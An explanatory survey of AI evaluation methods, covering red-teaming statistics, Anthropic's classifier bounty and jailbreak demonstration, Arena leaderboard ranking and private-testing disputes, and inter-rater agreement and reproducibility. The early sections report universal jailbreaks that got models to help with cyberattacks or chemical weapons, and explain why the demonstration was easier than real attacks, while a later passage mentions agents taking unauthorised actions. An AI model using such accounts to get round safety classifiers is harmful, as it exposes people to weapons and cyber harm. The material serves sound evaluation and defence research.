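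Even in this ideal case, zero successes are compatible with a success rate of 1%, and at that rate the next 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every success. If it misses half of them, the 1% bound doubles to about 2%.

### Why the rule fails for red-teaming

The rule requires attempts drawn at random from all those one wants to know about. Nobody has a list of all possible attacks to draw from, and red-teamers choose the ones they expect to work. If skilled people try their best ideas and fail, that may well be stronger evidence than 300 failures with random prompts, but no formula turns it into a percentage.

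Red-team attempts aren't independent either. Someone with an idea will usually try many versions of it, and if the idea is bad, all of them will fail. Suppose 300 attempts consist of ten ideas with 30 versions each, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together. Then there have been only ten trials, and the upper bound would be 26% rather than 1%, even if the ideas were a random sample.

Later attackers may also know things the testers didn't, have more time, or use better software. And the rule describes the average attempt, not the worst case.

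GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of the roughly 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's leaderboard, so the rule of three would put the attacks' success rate below 0.2%. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, wrote that a universal jailbreak had got the same model to help with cyberattacks. The rule of three assumes a random sample, and the leaderboard's attacks were not a random sample of what people would try.

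The absence of published jailbreaks is weaker evidence still, because people outside a company may not hear about a jailbreak that someone has found and reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that their bounty programmes on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons bar participants from disclosing findings without permission. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

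### A bounty that nobody won

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two exercises that tested one kind of safeguard and had different results. The safeguard uses classifiers to check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained these classifiers on synthetic examples of allowed and forbidden content.

The first exercise was a bug bounty on a prototype. Anthropic gave invited participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

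That result is impressive but narrow. A jailbreak that worked on nine of the ten questions would have counted as a failed attempt, so the count of zero doesn't mean that nobody obtained a harmful answer. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical, which may explain part of its resistance.

Anthropic improved the system and opened a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days no participant got past all eight. Then four did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had closed after those five days, it would have produced another null result.

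The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration, not much more than the total for the bounty. If every hour had the same chance of success, the bounty's 3,000 hours without success would imply, by the rule of three, an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The demonstration's one in 3,700 hours fits that bound. But hours of red-teaming aren't all equivalent, and the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them or investigated users who kept triggering them.

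Later attackers may need few human hours. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated method later succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers, although the method took months of research to develop.

The bounty therefore supports only the claim that a universal jailbreak was too hard for these participants to find in two months, on that version and with those questions. This is useful if the likely attacker has similar skills and less time. Reporting partial successes would make such a claim more informative. In the demonstration, all 339 participants passed the first question and four passed the last, which shows that the testers could break the system but few could do so on every question. From a report of only "no universal jailbreak", a reader could not tell whether everyone had failed the first question or several people had passed all but the last.

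## What does human evaluation measure, and how is it run?

Human evaluation more often measures how well a model handles ordinary requests, whereas red-teamers and bounty hunters try to make it fail. People either rate the model's outputs or use the model themselves, and researchers record their results.

Ratings depend on who gives them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. In the study, 802 US adults held 866 conversations, either with this chatbot or with a plain one built on the same language model. Clinicians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot was used, and the patients gave their own ratings. Both groups rated the specialised chatbot higher, but their ratings were not significantly correlated, so a clinician's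 rating of a conversation was not a reliable guide to the patient's. The ratings also don't measure whether the appointments went better.

### Four ways to rate an output

| Method | What the rater does | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Gives each output a score, for example from 1 to 5 | How good an output is by a fixed standard | Small differences, and differences in how raters use the numbers |
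| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two outputs | Small differences and overall preference | Whether either output was any good, and why one won |
| Error marking | Highlights each mistake and says how serious it is | Where an output went wrong | Qualities that aren't errors, such as a lively style |
| Expert rubric | A specialist checks the output against written criteria | Mistakes that only a specialist would notice | Anything not in the criteria, and how a lay reader would understand the output |

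The best method depends on what raters can judge. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had raters compare a model's next line in a conversation with the line a professional scriptwriter wrote. After two paid pilots, the researchers used a different scale for each quality. Raters scored similarity of content on five points and similarity of style on three, because people in the pilots had found five confusing for style. They answered yes or no to whether the line was a reasonable reply. The researchers had also tried asking which of two lines was more reasonable, but people couldn't answer consistently when both made sense.

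Raters of medical advice need to be experts. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team assessed 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe. Those chatbots are long out of date, but a lay rater may still accept a fluent answer that omits an important warning.

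### A rating study step by step

Researchers first choose the items for people to evaluate, and this choice determines how widely the results apply. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) studied how best to rate machine translation, using 97 passages from news, videos and social media posts, translated from English into Japanese. Its results are weaker evidence about how to rate translations of legal contracts or translations into Finnish.

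The guidelines then define what each score means. Zouhar and colleagues divided a scale from 0 to 100 into five bands. For example, a score from 65 to 80 means that the text keeps nearly all the meaning and needs light proofreading, while 25 to 40 means that it needs a major rewrite. In a small trial, clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a redesigned scale reduced the average gap between two raters' scores from 15.9 points to 13.4, but raters took about 11% longer per passage.

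The next step is to train and screen the raters. The raters in the translation study were professional translators who practised on examples with known errors before they began. Researchers who recruit from the general public often add a qualifying test of items that experts have already marked.

Blinding means withholding information that might influence the raters. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), two people classified how urgently each chatbot had told a user to seek help. They didn't know which chatbot had written the advice, what answer the researchers expected, or how the other person had classified it.

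Raters may also favour whichever output they read first, so researchers shuffle the order. Subasic and colleagues hid the source of each line but always showed the scriptwriter's line as option A, so an attentive rater could have learned which lines were the scriptwriter's.

Attention checks are items with a predictable answer. Subasic and colleagues mixed in random replies and reworded versions of the scriptwriter's own lines. As expected, the random replies got the lowest scores and the reworded lines the highest. Another check is to repeat items, as Zouhar and colleagues did with translations to see whether raters gave them the same score both times.

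The analysis usually produces an average for each system, with a margin of error. Five ratings of one reply provide less information than single ratings of five replies, because all five raters see the same peculiarities. Subasic and colleagues collected 153,578 sets of ratings covering only about 30,700 replies. Treating every rating as independent would make the margin of error too small.

### Rating several outputs at once

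Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether raters should see one translation at a time or several side by side. Raters marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The ten translations of each passage came from nine machine systems and a professional translator.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two raters | Average gap when one rater repeats an item | Errors marked per passage |
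|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations on screen together because raters needed 31% less time than with one, and two raters' scores were closer together. Individual raters did not become more consistent with themselves. The average gap between a rater's scores for a repeated item went from 9.7 to 10.5, which is well within the margin of error.

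Raters also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations at once. Some of the time saved may therefore come from less thorough reading, although the time per marked error fell too. A study that needs a complete list of errors might do better to show raters one translation at a time.

The protocol even affected the ranking. The professional translation came fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four. The scores near the top were close, so chance may explain part of the change. Translations also scored about half a point lower when a stronger one was on the same screen. Grouping translations randomly spreads this bias across all the systems.

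### How votes become a ranking

The best-known human evaluation of language models, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), uses pairwise comparison. It opened in 2023 as a public website. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in total.

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair, because some face weaker opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

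P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If A has a strength of 3 and its opponent has a strength of 1, A should win 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the votes between them. A program estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the actual votes most probable.

The formula also predicts results for models that have not been compared directly. If A wins 75% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, then A is three times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C. A is therefore 4.5 times as strong as C and should win 4.5/5.5 ≈ 82% of the votes between them.

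Arena converts strengths into ratings, with 400 points for each tenfold difference in strength. A lead of 100 points means an expected 64% of the votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary, lists Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1507 ± 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ± 4. A two-point lead means an expected 50.3% of the votes, so the two were effectively tied. Every model in the top ten had at least 1492 points, so the leader would be expected to win only about 52% of the votes against the tenth.

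Giving each model a single rating is a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, compared ratings with 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that votes between closely related models were more one-sided than the ratings implied. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A likely reason is that similar models give similar answers, so the few remaining differences decide the vote. Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, but a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one should look at direct votes between them.

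### Who votes, and what they reward

An arena omits most of the steps in a rating study. Voters choose their own prompts, receive no guidelines and need no expertise, but the prompts are varied and keep changing. Arena's published data don't identify voters, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that one person may have voted many times. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators strengthened two filters in July 2025. One removes surplus copies of very common prompts, about 10% of all votes, and the other removes conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to.

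Voters also respond to presentation. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduced a correction called style control. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that A beats B are log *a* − log *b*. Style control adds terms for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The program estimates their effects together with the models' strengths, so a model no longer gets credit for style that voters tend to reward in any model.

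Length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may remove too much. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and votes alone can't distinguish that from a preference for long answers.

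Evidence from a second arena supports this caution. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When they adjusted for formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into about 54 to 46. This fell to 11% when they also adjusted for length and language. A varied vocabulary had a larger association with winning, at 17%.

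The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. However, when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both, which seems right, since a reader who only wants to know what people prefer may not want the effects of presentation removed.

### The dispute over private testing

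In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena favoured a few large companies. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own models and believed they appeared in too few votes. Their main complaint was about private testing, in which a company could enter several unreleased versions of a model anonymously, see their scores, and release only the best one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private entries from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and none from academic labs.

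When many versions of a model are scored, the highest score tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good, because it partly reflects luck. As a test, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, or a standard error of about 11. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would be expected to score about 20 points too high.

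Arena replied that the two scores were within the margin of error and that any developer could test several versions, under rules public since March 2024. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It rejected the paper's much larger estimate because it came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena's objection is fair, and the paper is also inconsistent about the estimate, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another.

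New votes correct only for luck, though. If the versions differ, a company can gain a lasting advantage by choosing the one that best suits Arena's voters. Arena considers this a benefit, because developers learn which of their models people prefer. Meta's Llama 4 entry shows the risk. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. Willison thought that Arena's first response to the paper avoided the central problem, which is that companies have an incentive to game the rankings if they can hide their losing scores.

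Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several unreleased versions of a model and receive the results privately. A model tested this way keeps a "preliminary" label until enough people have voted on it after its release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. But it has not accepted their two most important proposals, which were to set a fixed public limit on the number of private versions and to publish every score.

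*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Not all of Arena's rankings come from votes any more. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a panel of LLM judges decides which sessions count as failures in its Alignment Index, which covers problems such as agents taking unauthorised actions.

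### Measuring people who use a model

Votes and ratings show what people think of an answer. To find out whether a system helps people, researchers have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't. If participants could choose their group, the more skilled or enthusiastic might choose the system and do better even if it didn't help them. Researchers therefore use a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign participants to use the system or join a control group.

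A study's result depends on what the control group gets. Tan and colleagues gave theirs a plain chatbot, so their study shows what the specialised instructions added, but not whether patients are better off with a chatbot than without one. Researchers can also commit to an analysis in advance, so they can't later choose the one with the most striking result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a physical laboratory, registered its statistical plan before the researchers learned which participants had used a language model.

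A model can score much higher on its own than people do when they use it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Bean and others with 1,298 members of the public. Models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the medical scenarios, while people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

Since the models clearly had the medical knowledge, much of it must have been lost in the conversation. A person may leave out an important symptom, or fail to recognise the right suggestion among several. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* attributes part of the problem to tests that present the model with a complete, well-worded case, whereas real patients are often vague and may play down their symptoms. For the paper's demonstration, physicians wrote four conversations that start with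 incomplete, misspelled messages and reveal the danger only gradually. The demonstration tested whether models asked the necessary questions before giving advice.

Users' own impressions can be wrong too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, so each programmer worked under both conditions. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

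AI coding tools have improved a great deal since then, and 16 people working on familiar projects are too few to support conclusions about programmers in general. The more lasting result is that the programmers misjudged how the tools affected their speed. A survey of them would have wrongly shown a large gain.

Similar trials measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do, on tasks that could be dangerous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The tasks were done on a computer and were dual-use, meaning the same skills serve legitimate research and could help someone cause harm. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and over 17% for those with language models. The second group was therefore roughly 3.5 times as accurate. The paper says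 4.16 times, but that number is a ratio of odds.

The uplift varied greatly between tests. In one coding test, novices with a model scored 0.778 on average and those without scored 0.167. In a virology test with long written answers, novices with a model scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, so the models gave no measurable help.

Unlike the people in the medical study, these novices often did about as well with a model as the models did alone, or even better. A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to what its users will achieve, since their results can be better or worse than the score suggests. These results also do not show what the novices could have done in a real laboratory, where they would have had to apply the model's advice through long practical procedures.

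## How far do raters agree, and can their results be repeated?

Because ratings depend on who gives them, researchers usually have several people judge the same outputs and check how often they agree. Low agreement suggests that other raters might have produced a different result. Raters can also agree because they share a mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are right.

### Agreement beyond chance

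Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is misleadingly high when one label is rare, as "harmful" often is. Suppose two raters read the same 100 responses and each flags 10 as harmful, but only five responses are flagged by both. Their raw agreement is 90%, because they also agree on the 85 responses that neither flagged. Yet they agree on only a third of the 15 responses that at least one of them flagged.

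Raters who flagged responses at random would also agree most of the time. If each flags 10%, both will flag a given response 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and neither will flag it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each rater had flagged 50 responses and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

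On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate", but *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary. Chance agreement also has several definitions. One definition, in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, assumes that each rater tosses a fair coin. This would put chance agreement in the first example at 50% and raise the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.80 for the same ratings. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*, Cohen's method of estimating chance agreement has recently been criticized, and an alternative by Gwet has become more popular. A study should therefore name its coefficient and publish the counts used to calculate it.

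Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort the same items into categories. Many studies have more raters, and not everyone rates every item. Researchers then often use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of raters and missing ratings. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale, 4 versus 5 counts less than 1 versus 5. Alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the two raters who shared five flags, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

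Alpha is unstable when a label is very rare. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, had people read papers on natural language processing (NLP) and record what each one reported about its raters. The readers gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, but their average alpha was only 0.585. Alpha was negative for the raters' nation of origin, which very few papers mentioned. The researchers attribute the negative value to the shortage of cases and warn against treating it as real disagreement.

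### Why raters disagree

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to check for. A careless rater may finish much faster than everyone else, give every item the same label, or score the same item differently the second time. Researchers can remove such raters, but they need to set the rules for removal before they see how it affects the result.

Unclear guidelines cause even careful raters to disagree. Without instructions on whether a refusal that repeats a slur counts as toxic, each rater has to guess. Better guidelines and training can help, as the translation trial suggested.

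Some items are hard to judge. The readers in the NLP survey agreed closely, with an alpha above 0.8, on details that papers usually state outright, such as pay. They agreed less about raters' expertise, which they often had to infer from a vague description, and no instruction could have supplied the missing information.

Finally, two attentive people who understand the guidelines may disagree because their values or cultures differ. One may find a joke about religion harmless while the other finds it hateful. Such disagreement should persist when they repeat the task, and it may correlate with the raters' age, nationality or religion.

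These causes are hard to separate in practice. An instruction to "flag offensive content" is unclear and leaves room for raters' own values. A stricter rule would raise agreement, but partly because all the raters would be applying the values of whoever wrote it.

### What DICES shows about safety ratings

For *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per item than usual to study how views of safety vary. The main part of the dataset has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 raters, recruited in the United States across age and ethnic groups, judged every conversation. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

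The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 gave 36,400 verdicts, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The researchers removed six of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. This difference may be due to chance, because the groups are small, but filtering out careless raters can change whose views the average represents.

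Which groups agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed significantly more than the other groups on a coefficient of inter-rater reliability, but when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed significantly more and multiracial raters significantly less. The results may differ because a group that calls most conversations safe will have large majorities even if its members disagree about which ones are unsafe. Neither measure shows which group found the chatbot more dangerous.

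Safety specialists at Google also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations a specialist chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. The same chatbot would therefore look much safer if its developer used the majority's labels. The specialists also write Google's rating guidelines and may have applied them more strictly, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the majority missed real harm.

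Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences of belief from rater error or poor task design. The dataset also covers few conversations, all with one early chatbot. But even 104 people who had passed a quality check often disagreed, which is good evidence that a handful of raters can't represent everyone.

### More items or more raters per item

A budget for 1,000 ratings could pay for one rating each of 1,000 responses, or for 20 ratings each of 50 responses. Using more raters per response measures more precisely how people divide over it, but leaves money for fewer responses, so the evaluation covers less of what the model does. Researchers commonly use three to five raters per response.

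Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to find the best division. They fitted a statistical model to existing collections of ratings, including DICES and a set of 107,620 social media comments labelled for toxicity. They then generated answers for two imaginary AI models, one that answered as the human raters would and one that did so with added noise, and examined how many ratings a statistical test needed to show that the first model was better.

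The result depended on the metric. Accuracy compares only the majority label for each item, while total variation compares the whole distribution of answers. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic, and a model gives that answer 90% of the time. The model's majority label matches the human one, so accuracy shows no problem, but total variation shows that the model's answers are far more one-sided than people's.

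For accuracy, the smallest sufficient number of ratings was 1,000 on the DICES data and 2,500 on the toxicity data, both with one rating per item. For total variation, it was 500 on the DICES data, with 80 per item, and 1,000 on the toxicity data, with 120 per item. The paper's main finding is that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough, almost always with more than 10 per item. That is good advice for studying the spread of opinion, but not for estimating accuracy. Korn and Welty (2026) make the same distinction in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a plain-language account of the work.

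Adding raters per item can even make an accuracy comparison less reliable when the total number of ratings is fixed. With 2,500 ratings on the toxicity data, the better model came out ahead in 86% of simulated comparisons when 2,500 items had one rating each, but in only 41% when 25 items had 100 each. A majority vote over many answers cancels out much of the weaker model's noise, and with only 25 items the result depends heavily on chance.

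The recommendation for total variation also limits how many conversations can be tested. At 80 ratings per item, 500 ratings cover only about six conversations. That is enough to distinguish two simulated models that differ in the same way on every item, but a real model might fail on a topic that none of the six includes.

Other studies of the trade-off seem to conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), by the same four researchers as *Forest vs Tree*, reports that as many as 100 ratings per item can make a result more reproducible for the same budget. Both may be right, because the ranking study had only three ratings per item and so couldn't test large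 numbers of them.

All these budgets may be too low if the same people rate many items. A harsh rater who judges 50 responses pushes all 50 scores in the same direction, so those ratings provide less information than 50 ratings from 50 people. *Forest vs Tree* treated the ratings of different items as independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (May 2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead drew repeated samples from real ratings and tracked who gave each one. The table compares the smallest sufficient budgets with and without this tracking. "Spread of answers" is the average difference between two distributions of labels, much like total variation.

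| Data and measure | Ratings needed, raters not tracked | Ratings needed, raters tracked |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (40 per item) | 5,000 (40 per item) |
| DICES, spread of answers | 1,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1 per item) | 2,500 (1 per item) |
| Toxicity, spread of answers | 500 (9 per item) | 1,000 (20 per item) |

Tracking raters never lowered the budget, and for accuracy on the toxicity data it multiplied the budget by five. The researchers tested only certain budgets, so the figures for DICES stayed the same even though tracking had an effect. At 5,000 ratings, tracking raised the *p*-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045. (A *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.) These figures are for a weaker model with 30% of its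 answers altered at random. With 20% altered, 50,000 ratings were not enough to show a difference in accuracy on DICES when the researchers tracked raters.

The two papers also reach different results on the same data. For accuracy on DICES, *Forest vs Tree* arrived at 1,000 ratings with one per item, and the 2026 paper at 5,000 with 40 per item, even without tracking. They simulated ratings and noise differently, so neither number is a safe rule. Someone planning a study would do better to collect a small pilot sample and run a simulation on it, using the size of difference they need to detect. Pandita, Korn and colleagues have not checked their recommendations against newly collected ratings, because that would have cost more than their lab could afford.

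### Repeating published evaluations

A more direct test of reliability is to rerun a published study with other raters. An international project called ReproHum tried to do this for NLP, but most studies were impossible to rerun.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. They set aside 61, including those that needed specialists such as doctors or would have required paying raters more than $2,000. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 had enough public information for anyone to repeat their human evaluations. The team wrote to each paper's authors, and 39% replied. Many of those who replied couldn't help, most often because they had left a position, usually as a graduate student, and the files no longer existed.

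Only 13% of the papers were both practical to repeat and well enough documented. The team chose six experiments and found flaws or errors in five. They therefore changed their plan and decided to standardise the experiments, correcting them where necessary, before having two labs repeat each one.

The results appeared in ReproNLP, a series of joint exercises for research groups. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compares eight new repetitions with the six original evaluations. It measures how much the scores vary as a percentage of their mean, with a correction for the small number of studies. Variation of up to about 10% counts as good reproducibility, from 10% to about 30% as medium, and anything higher as poor.

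| What raters judged | Raters in the original | Variation in scores | Pairs of systems in the same order as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative a summary in another language was | 7 | 1% | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase was closer in meaning | Unknown (120 in each repeat) | 4% | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| How readable questions about children's stories were | 5 | 26% | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 30% | 6 of 15 |
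| The overall quality of a summary of a long document | 4 | 34% | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether a scientific definition contained errors | 2 | 59% | 1 of 3 |

For the children's stories, the new raters scored all three sources of questions 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5 than the original raters had, but ranked them in the same order. A reader could therefore trust the original comparison, but not an individual score, such as 4.7 for readability.

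For the scientific definitions, the repeat did not reproduce even the ranking of the three systems. The original raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions, while the raters in the repeat found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%. The system that originally had the fewest errors now had the most, and the differences between systems almost disappeared.

Of the 26 evaluations ReproNLP covered from 2023 to 2025, eight had good reproducibility by the same cut-offs, 13 medium and five poor. Evaluations were usually more reproducible when they had more raters or only two or three possible answers. Results also varied somewhat less when raters chose between outputs (16% on average) than when they scored each one separately (23%). The two least reproducible results came from tasks in which raters had to count something, such as redundant statements. These patterns are plausible, but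 26 evaluations are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

These studies are probably also better than average, because a study could be included only if its authors had kept their records and were willing to share them. Some repeats supported the original findings. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) collected new rankings of explanations for 40 fact-checks and confirmed the original study's main conclusions.

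Two labs can also get different results when they repeat the same study. *ReproHum #0927-03*, by Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, and *ReproHum #0927-3* both report repeats of an evaluation of DExperts, a method for steering a language model away from toxic text. Dinkar and colleagues could not reproduce the original fluency results, and their raters were more inclined to prefer one response over the other. In the other repeat, raters found DExperts' text less toxic and more fluent than the original raters had, and they also gave the competing methods higher scores. If one lab had rated DExperts and the other a competitor, the difference between raters could have looked like a difference between methods.

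### How papers describe their raters

Readers who can't repeat a study can still ask who the raters were. In June 2026, Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined this question by using a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 NLP papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a sample that people had also read, the model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other.

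| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Guidelines available to readers | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Most papers give the size of a study and the source of its raters, but few give the details a reader needs to judge whether those raters could do the task. For example, a report that "crowd workers" rated 500 Finnish translations doesn't show whether the workers spoke Finnish. Researchers may have taken steps they didn't report, such as training their raters. Reporting rates across all NLP papers may be lower, because the search favoured papers that feature human ratings prominently.

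Throughout the period, studies that evaluate models reported less about their raters than studies that build datasets. This is a serious weakness, because the ratings in an evaluation often support the paper's main claim. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech did not consistently report more, although a rater's background matters most there. A toxicity classifier trained on the judgements of raters nobody has described has the same weakness.

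Reporting about raters improved from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 the main NLP conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their raters, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump in reporting afterwards, and progress slowed. They recommend reporting raters' recruitment, training, language skills and pay, along with the guidelines they were given, for every task. When the judgement is subjective, they recommend adding details such as age, gender and nationality. They also caution against collecting sensitive personal data that a study does not need.

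### Noise to average away, or information to keep

Researchers differ on how to score items that raters disagree about. The traditional view is that each item has one right label and that disagreement is noise. A majority vote or an average removes much of it, and the study reports a single score with a margin of error. This approach makes sense for questions of fact, such as whether a definition contains an error. It also suits a test of whether a response breaks a written policy, because a rater who dislikes the policy can still apply it correctly.

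Other researchers instead treat much of the disagreement as information, especially when raters judge toxicity and safety. If a third of attentive raters find a reply hateful, reporting that share is more accurate than labelling the reply "not hateful". These researchers publish every rating, compare whole distributions of answers, and report results for each group of raters separately. Google DeepMind's *STAR* exercise similarly kept the ratings of two annotators who disagreed alongside the arbitrator's.

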